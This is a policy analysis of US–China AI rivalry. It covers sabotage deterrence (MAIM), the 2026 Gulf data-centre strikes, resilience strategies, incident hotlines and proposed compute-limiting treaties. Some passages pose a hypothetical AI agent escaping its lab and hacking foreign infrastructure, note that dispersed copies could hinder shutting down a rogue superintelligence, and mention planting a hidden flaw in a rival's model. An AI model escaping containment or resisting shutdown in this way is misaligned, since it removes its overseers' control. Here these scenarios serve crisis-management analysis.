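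The longest delays come from destroying 90% of a country's chips and then 90% of the new ones every month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, and the general estimate is a delay of one to five years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites. This would be nearly impossible for China, which has more targets to reach and fewer forces overseas. An attack by China would also damage the supply of Nvidia chips that its own companies depend on.

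These estimates may be too low. Private investors might stop paying for data centres that an enemy could bomb, and the model leaves out attacks on power stations and people. But a longer delay would not necessarily be safer. The victim would probably move its work into fortified sites under military control and put weapons ahead of safety research. In the earlier example based on Fearon's theory of war, a three-year delay was worth at most a 7.3% risk of nuclear escalation, and strikes on dozens of sites in the United States or China would very likely carry a greater risk.

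Cyberattacks are less provocative, but developers can recover from them more easily. They monitor training closely and save copies of a model as it develops, so they can return to the last sound version. An attacker who exploits a software flaw also reveals it, so the victim can repair it. In the exercises that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI programmes, and development slowed on both sides but never stopped.

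Sabotage might do more harm by making people distrust a model than by damaging it. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then hesitate to use the model for anything important. A bluff would take few resources and destroy nothing, but American engineers would search for the flaw and might eventually conclude that there was none.

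### The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026 there was little evidence of how a military attack would affect a large commercial data centre. On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. Amazon then confirmed that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the strike in the Emirates was the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

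The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) notes that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras could keep out intruders but not missiles. Amazon groups its data centres into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. But TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so many customers' backup plans failed.

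More attacks followed until early April. At the end of that month, Amazon told customers to restore inaccessible resources from remote backups and said that repairs would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. The attacks badly disrupted banks and other services in the region but did not cause the kind of worldwide failure that faulty software at Amazon has caused before.

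These events support both sides of the debate about MAIM. A state much weaker than the United States put an American company's data centres out of action for months, so the buildings are as vulnerable as Hendrycks and colleagues believe. Yet customers who had copies of their data elsewhere could move and continue working. A company training an AI model could also continue if it had saved the model at another site with enough spare chips. For the largest training projects, finding those chips would be harder than saving a copy of the model.

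The attacks are weaker evidence about escalation. Iran was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop an AI project. The sites were in small countries within easy range of its drones. The attacks therefore don't indicate how Washington would react if China attacked a data centre in Texas in peacetime.

In the American debate that followed, Emily Harding's CSIS paper *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* urges the government to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force". She would not specify which companies the policy covered. The proposal was clearly meant to deter further attacks, since Iranian media had by then published a list of 29 more sites belonging to American technology companies. If Washington adopted it, China would also face a greater risk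 in moving up MAIM's escalation ladder, and might not know at which rung the United States would respond with force.

### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to put numbers on the prediction. He takes the United States as the leader and splits the argument into three premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
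- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM constrains the United States. Delaney has doubts about China's expectations partly because many influential people there do not believe that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. He thinks Washington might back down because the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also offer to slow its own development in return. But American leaders might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, or fear looking weak.

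The same figures imply a 17% chance of a conflict in which China has attacked and neither side has yielded, because they put the chance of an effective Chinese attack at 42% and the chance that the United States then does not back down at 40%. The 25% counted as success also includes real attacks, so it measures how often sabotage would force a change of course, which is a lower standard than deterring the bid in advance. The three estimates behind these figures are personal guesses. If each were ten points higher, the chance of success would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

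Delaney thinks that whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Someone who expects a hurried project to lose control of its AI may accept some risk of war to slow it down, while someone who thinks safety research is going well has little reason to.

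Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot hope to keep up in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. The United States could not deter Russia by threatening to sabotage Russian AI in return, because Russia has little advanced AI to lose.

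## Would resilience and reassurance work better than threats?

A country that cannot deter sabotage by threatening the same in return can still make its AI programme harder to destroy or give rivals less reason to attack it. It can do either without a treaty. In 2026 RAND published two strategies that rely on these ideas. Unlike MAIM, neither requires states to prepare attacks on one another's data centres.

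### Three ways to avert an attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups a government's options into three approaches: protect, threaten, and reassure.

Protection makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. A government can intercept attackers, hide its facilities, harden them, or spread the work over enough sites, at home and in allied countries, that no single loss stops it. What hardening involves depends on the target, since a data centre needs defending against missiles, software against hackers, and researchers against assassins and bribes. Most of these measures cost money up front and slow the work down, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. (Mueller also includes destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them, which could start the war it was meant to prevent.)

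Protection alone cannot deter very cheap attacks. If a cyberattack costs $1 million and success would be worth more than $1 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance makes it worth trying. To be deterred, the attacker must also fear consequences beyond the money spent on the attack.

Threats of retaliation can add that cost. They also add little expense for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a threat to the attacker's AI alone may not deter a country that is losing the race, and larger threats are harder to believe. Nobody expects a nuclear response to a corrupted training run, for example. Mueller notes that putting likely targets near civilians would make retaliation more believable, because an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend keeping those targets away from civilians.

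The main limit on this approach is the difficulty of identifying the attacker. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 units from an attack and lose 20 from retaliation. The threat then works only if the attacker thinks its victim is more than 25% likely to identify it. If the chance is 10%, the loss from retaliation would have to be more than 50. The problem is smaller for the most destructive attacks, since no country could bomb American data centres anonymously, and attacks that are easy to hide often do less damage.

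Reassurance makes peace more attractive. To show why this matters, Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. To reassure them, the United States could offer joint projects between American and Chinese companies, or be more open about its own work. It could even leave its data centres exposed to attack, though this would be hard because there are so many and private companies own them.

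Foreign governments judge a country by its actions more than its words, and they change their minds slowly. Rewards therefore work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Withdrawing the benefits also requires some attribution, because a government has to know who broke the bargain. Mueller thinks that, for now, reassurance may work better with other countries than between the United States and China.

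### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. It would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards. The strategy is not meant to win or slow the race to AGI.

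If this worked, a rival would gain little by attacking American AI, and Washington would have less reason to panic if China reached AGI first. But some counters would be more provocative than others. Defending American bases against drone swarms would probably worry China much less than building thousands of cheap ballistic missile interceptors, which could threaten its second-strike capability.

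*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique on a blog, says the strategy includes a new agency to speed up the American response and a national intelligence centre for AI, and questions the claim that all this would be "relatively low-cost". It also argues that it is contradictory to doubt that states can tell when a rival is near AGI while relying on spies to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The contradiction is only partial, because a new weapon usually has to leave the laboratory for testing and production, which gives spies a chance to detect it. A cyberweapon might give no such warning.

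### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium in early 2026 as an alternative to MAIM. It has four elements:

1. Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would make this official doctrine, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.
2. Intelligence. The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to trace attacks. The think tank IFP likewise wants American intelligence agencies to improve their work on foreign AI development.
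3. Continued investment. The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
4. Resilience. The United States would protect its AI industry and prepare the whole of society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this the most important element.

The case for putting resilience first depends on which dangers are most likely. Mazarr expects a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. The deliberate attacks might rarely come from another great power, in which case bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

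Resilient Equilibrium still relies partly on threats. Mazarr wants resilience to do for AI what secure nuclear forces did in the Cold War, by preserving enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

### What a government would build

The main measures differ in how much they are likely to worry a rival:

| Measure | Example | Likely effect on a rival |
|---|---|---|
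| Dispersal | Spread computing and copies of models over many sites | Worrying if the sites are secret |
| Redundancy | Keep spare power supplies, chips and backups | Mild concern, since spare chips can also train models |
| Hardened command systems | Give the armed forces several independent communication links | Mostly reassuring, since leaders can wait before retaliating |
| Cyber defence | Repair software flaws and limit what AI agents can access | Mild concern, since it also keeps out spies |
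| Biosecurity | Detect outbreaks early and prepare treatments | Very little concern, since diseases cross borders |
| Working in degraded conditions | Keep manual controls and practise using them | Very little concern |

James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks redundant communications and secure control systems should be a priority even with today's technology. He adds that if both sides suspect hackers are in their networks, each will be less confident that a complicated attack would work, which might make war slightly less likely.

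The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed why manual alternatives are useful. The security company sent customers a faulty software update that crashed their Windows computers, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites an estimate that the outage cost about $13 billion worldwide, and expects similar accidents with AI agents. To limit the damage, companies could cap how fast an agent may act, log what it does and include a switch to stop it. Infrastructure operators could keep older or manual systems in working order.

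Some of the preparation is organisational. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan agreed before the crisis. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends regular exercises for government, companies and nonprofits, and a formal way to learn from each incident.

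Most of these measures work whether the cause is China, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI. Jackson counts this as a major advantage, because a government can use them before investigators identify the cause. In the imaginary crisis over Taiwan, for example, a second satellite link might have let the president wait.

Paying for protective measures is harder. Jackson recalls a problem that researchers described after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company may not invest in protection if a less careful company's failures can still harm it, so everyone may spend too little. Mueller also expects private AI companies to resist measures that slow them down unless someone convinces them of the need. Government rules or insurance could give them a stronger incentive.

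### Can resilience win the race?

Jackson offers companies and governments a more selfish reason to invest. Using advanced AI profitably takes much longer than the race to reach it first, and accidents, misuse and unrest reduce the benefit along the way. A country that handles these problems better could overtake one that started earlier. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's.

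Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country 10 units of benefit a year and does the winner 9 units of harm, so the winner gains 1 unit a year. The runner-up starts two years later but is more resilient. It suffers 5% less harm, or 8.55 units, so it gains 1.45 units a year and catches up about six and a half years after the winner started. If the winner suffered only 5 units of harm a year, a runner-up with the same 5% advantage would catch up only after 42 years. Resilience therefore lets the runner-up catch up quickly only if AI does almost as much harm as good.

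The argument could still make war less likely, because a government has less reason to attack if it believes that coming second is not a permanent defeat. Companies might also have less reason to cut corners. Jackson finds that American and Chinese strategy documents discuss AI risks but mostly do not treat managing them as a source of national advantage.

However, Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme outcomes and the possibility that a rival would attack to deny the winner its benefits. The runner-up has to be free to keep competing over the long term, and a state with a decisive advantage could stop it.

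### The trade-off between protection and transparency

The measures that protect an AI programme can also make it look more threatening. If China moved its best chips into secret underground sites, an American attack would be less likely to succeed, but American analysts would know less about how close China was to superintelligence and might assume the worst. Inspectors would also find it harder to confirm that the known sites were the only ones. Mueller says that a state cannot maximise its protection and also remain as vulnerable as possible to reassure its rivals.

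In Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system, but he also wants the United States to be transparent about its posture and to know as much as possible about China's programme. If China also hid parts of its AI system, it would be concealing what American intelligence was trying to find.

The Cold War suggests a partial solution. Each superpower could count the other's missile submarines while they were being built or in port, without knowing where they were at sea. A government could similarly declare how many advanced chips it had and keep some of their locations secret. But data centres are much easier to hide than submarine construction, so a rival would have less reason to trust the declared total.

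A better starting point is protection that doesn't hide the programme's size or purpose. Backup power, repair crews and stronger defences at known sites make an attack less rewarding. Mueller finds that many such measures pose little or no threat to others, and considers getting better at tracing attacks clearly desirable.

### Pledges and continued investment

A promise not to attack a rival's AI is easy to make and break. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He sees promises as a baseline for further confidence-building measures.

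The promise would also help the leader more than the country behind. If the United States is ahead, it may have little reason to attack China's programme anyway, so its pledge gives China little protection it lacked, while China gives up one of its few means of stopping an American superintelligence. China's main worry would be what the United States would do with its lead, which is again the commitment problem. American restraint in using new capabilities addresses that worry better than the pledge does, though it cannot bind a later president.

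The continued investment Mazarr calls for could also drive both countries to expand even if each wants only to keep level, because each might overestimate the other's programme. Suppose both start with equal programmes and each repeatedly expands to match its estimate of the other's, which is always 10% too high. After five rounds, both programmes are 61% larger. Secret data centres would make such errors more likely.

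Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Mazarr's strategy involves restraint in attacks but not in AI development, so it could reduce the risk of war while leaving companies under the same pressure to neglect safety. AGI Rideout has the same gap, because it takes no position on how fast AI should advance.

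### Loss of control and a fast takeoff

Resilience measures can contain an AI that misbehaves in limited ways. Jackson suggests equipping data centres to shut down one customer's system without cutting off all the others, and Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his programme. But if a superintelligence were acting against its makers, dispersal could help it, because keeping copies of a model at 50 protected sites to make it harder for an enemy to destroy also makes it harder for its owner to switch off.

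A very fast takeoff would make both RAND strategies difficult to carry out. Governments need years to harden power grids and build new communication networks, but an intelligence explosion might produce new methods of attack within months. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that riding out the transition might then only postpone defeat. Pimpale thinks that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures fast enough to keep a credible nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blogger's essay, likewise argues that nuclear weapons probably only give a state more time, which it cannot use well enough without comparable AI. If so, resilience offers much more to the United States and China than to Russia.

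Mazarr's main answer is that AI will advance in many small, uneven steps. He adds that his strategy would still have "shock absorbers" if a more sudden danger arose. That is plausible for a short scare, when better intelligence and surviving forces could persuade leaders to wait, but much less convincing if one side can find new weaknesses faster than the other can repair them. The faster AI research of 2026 makes that scenario harder to dismiss. Threats of sabotage would have just as little time to work.

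## What can hotlines and US–China talks achieve?

Resilient systems give leaders more time in a crisis, but leaders could still mistake an accident for an attack. Governments use confidence-building measures to make that mistake less likely. These are exchanges of information or promises of restraint, such as hotlines, advance notice of missile tests, and rules for warships that meet at sea. They do not limit either side's forces or research.

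*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) puts the US–China agreements on AI in this category, not under arms control. The agreements are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement system, and do not change which country is ahead.

A confidence-building measure helps most when something dangerous has happened by mistake and the side responsible wants to explain. It helps much less when a government intends to attack. It also doesn't solve the commitment problem, since a promise made over a hotline is no more binding than any other.

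### Two Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened at the end of August. It carried written messages by teleprinter rather than phone calls, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to get the wording right.

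The hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours. Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages in a few days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was entering the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin what the aircraft were doing. Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt.

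Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Leaders could also lie over the hotline. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and killed the head of its government. When President Carter protested, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops.

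The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions and near misses, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

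John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations may explain part of the early fall, but relations had been poor for several years when Lehman spoke. The agreement was less useful against deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied their right to pass through its waters.

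The hotline is easier to copy for AI than the naval agreement, which relies on captains seeing other ships and recognising breaches of the rules. An AI incident may begin inside a private company's computers, where the other government cannot see it and the company may not notice it for some time.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials saw the talks as a way to manage AI's risks, while China saw them more as part of an effort to stabilize the overall relationship.

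That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement still allows AI to be used for warning and advice, and it provides no way to check compliance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 deal, called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

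Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Few details followed until 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main dangers, including runaway AI agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

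After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments described the result differently. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and "AI incidents".

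The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American version does not restrict the talks to systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Lonergan notes that China's account of the leaders' meeting also included a principle that AI "must be kept under human control".

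Neither text defined an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command. Each would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

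### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting of about an hour, overshadowed by new American restrictions on AI chips. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

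Bessent described the main result on AI in an interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The pledge would go well beyond the Lima statement, because it also covers conventional weapons and cyberattacks. But Bessent's wording moves between "any military decisions" and "major" operations, and human involvement could mean one person approving a hundred targets in a minute. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Separately, The Science Diplomat reported that governments at a UN conference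 in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

It is unclear whether the two countries have held a round of the dialogue since September. Chinese reports had said the next round would be in Shenzhen, but five days after the summit Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

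### An AI incident from detection to decision

A recent near miss illustrates one kind of accident that worries both governments. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN story, based on four sources, that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

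The Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. CNN published the story two days before Bessent met He Lifeng, though neither government has linked the two events.

An alert channel would not have corrected the chatbot's mistake, because the Americans planning the raid believed the report. The careful analyst did more good than a hotline could have. The channel would have become useful if the troops had boarded the ship, because Washington would then have needed to explain quickly that it had made a mistake and was not starting a blockade. It would also have had to admit how its forces were using AI.

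An accident that spreads from one country to the other depends much more on the channel. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that rivals with so little trust could easily take a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory during a period of tension over Taiwan:

1. Detection. Engineers find that the agent has left its test environment and is breaking into computers abroad, including those of a Chinese electricity company.
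2. Report. The laboratory calls a government duty officer, who must be reachable at any hour and have the authority to contact Beijing. If the laboratory first spends a day consulting lawyers, China may find the intruder before Washington knows about it.
3. Threshold. The officer decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. If the rule required proof of damage, the officer would have to wait for a blackout. A better rule would cover any AI that is out of its owner's control and likely to reach the other country's essential systems.
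4. Alert. Within an hour, Washington sends a short message that makes clear what it does not yet know. It gives the internet addresses the agent is using, the software flaw it exploits and a way to block it, but keeps the model's weights and design secret.
5. Check. Chinese engineers look for the agent at those addresses and test the suggested fix. They tell Washington what they find.
6. Decision. Chinese leaders decide whether they are dealing with an accident or the start of an attack.

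The last decision is hard because an attacker might send the same message as a cover story. As an invented example, suppose Chinese leaders initially see a 50% chance that the intrusion is an accident. They believe Washington would send an alert after 90% of accidents, but also during 60% of deliberate attacks. A bare message saying "this was a mistake" then raises their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

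If the alert also explains how to stop the agent, an attacker would rarely send it, because doing so would ruin the attack. If an attacker would send it only 5% of the time, the probability of an accident rises to 95%. China would still have to search for other intruders, because an attacker might sacrifice one operation to hide a second.

On the same figures, the probability of an accident falls to about 10% if no alert arrives, because Washington would nearly always have reported an accident. Silence would then look suspicious, even though the laboratory may not have noticed that its agent was gone. A channel that carried only alerts could therefore make an undetected accident more dangerous, so each side also needs a way to ask about something it has found, and a promise of a prompt answer.

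### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have publicly settled almost none of these points. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. By mid-November, nobody had publicly named the channel's staff or explained what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

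People involved on the Chinese side said there was too little time in September for concrete questions, so they planned to take them up in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republishes a commentary that cites them and lists what the two sides still need to settle for the channel: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report. Huxiu's article adds the question of who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China does not want the United States to set that threshold alone.

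Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a permanent body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set the procedure for alerts and review each incident afterwards. Technical officials, companies, cybersecurity specialists and the armed forces would take part. Reviewing a small incident can help officials learn whether the other side's explanation was true, which gives them a reason to believe or doubt the next one.

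Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. They take it as evidence that the two countries can sustain a narrow, regular dialogue. That dialogue has also been fragile. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

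American and Soviet leaders answered each other on the hotline even when they were threatening or lying to each other. American and Chinese leaders do not yet have that habit. A promise to keep the AI channel open during every political dispute may be more useful than a perfect definition of an incident, and regular test messages would at least show that someone was on duty.

### Talking without trust

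Talks can be useful to a government that expects the other side to mislead it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who calls dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going". Even evasive answers can indicate what Chinese officials worry about and which agency is in charge. In Fearon's terms, this information may prevent a war that starts from a false belief about who is ahead.

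Chu also hopes to learn about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read that, which gives them a reason to say little. Exchanges will probably be most candid on subjects where knowledge gives neither side an advantage, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to make a virus. Tsinghua CISS likewise considers misuse by nonstate actors the most promising place to start.

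Some American conservatives think talks can do harm. Before Xi's visit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) feared that a friendly process would restrain American responses while Chinese pressure continued. It argued that Washington should judge stability by whether China stops its coercion, not by whether the leaders keep meeting. This is a fair warning about summits, which both presidents want to present as successes. It applies much less to a hotline call in which a duty officer reports a runaway AI agent, because the call does not require either country to concede anything on Taiwan or trade.

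The motive to race is largely unaffected. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Bessent has insisted that the military pledge has nothing to do with competition over AI. Nine days before Xi's state visit began, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against expecting the two leaders to slow AI down, but also against ruling it out.

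Abraham and colleagues' models of racing suggest that talk alone would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but that in a coordination game, regular talks could make each country confident enough of the other's restraint to hold back too. If the two sides also compared safety tests and both found serious failures, they might see the race as more dangerous. Neither government has described this as the purpose of the dialogue.

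Brookings expects that the talks could cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building had restored some trust. The Soviet and American navies had years of annual meetings to build trust. The US and China may have much less time, since some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

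## What limits on AI development have been proposed?

Hotlines and talks leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it can. An agreed limit would restrict that development, which could weaken the motive for a preventive attack. A government has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres if it is confident that nobody is using them to build superintelligence.

One early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, on principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later proposals range from a complete halt to a request for better tools:

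| Proposal | What it restricts | Who takes part | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, AI research and unmonitored chips | The United States and China, then all other states | Crossing a fixed limit | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Joint project | Advanced AI work outside one shared organisation | As many states as will join | Any rival project | Members' own laws and control of chips |
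| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | AI beyond an agreed, adjustable level | A coalition that European states could start | Dangerous work inside or outside the organisation | Shared off-switches, then action by individual states |
| AI cartel | Military AI that looks civilian | Leading states and companies | Breaking a common standard | Audits and exclusion from markets |
| Employees' pacing letter | Nothing yet | The US government first, then others | Undecided | Undecided |

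### A draft treaty to stop the race

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty with 15 articles. It limits the number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

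- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- A model that existed before the treaty may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The upper limit is deliberately lower than the compute leading developers used in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers of self-driving cars or medical tools could get exemptions.

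The treaty would also require every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat.

That would change if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what almost 3,900 do today. The treaty would therefore ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and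 colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but let other countries continue, one of those countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over many years, which could take decades.

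The treaty assumes, as Scher and colleagues believed in 2025, that running existing models would not do much to advance superintelligence. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true, because AI is already speeding up the company's research. If governments limited only training, people could still use today's models to search for better methods, so governments would also have to control how the models are used. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop AI development early.

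### One project instead of many

A joint project would let development continue in one place. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would give one international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. Miles Brundage has argued for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would pool their resources.

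A shared project addresses the commitment problem more directly than a promise does, because no member grows stronger while the others wait. It also removes the need to hurry. But whoever controlled the project's superintelligence could dominate everyone else, so the members would have to agree on how to share power before the project succeeded. A member could also copy the models and leave. MIRI's team suggests considering an internationally monitored project near the end of a halt, after safety research has advanced.

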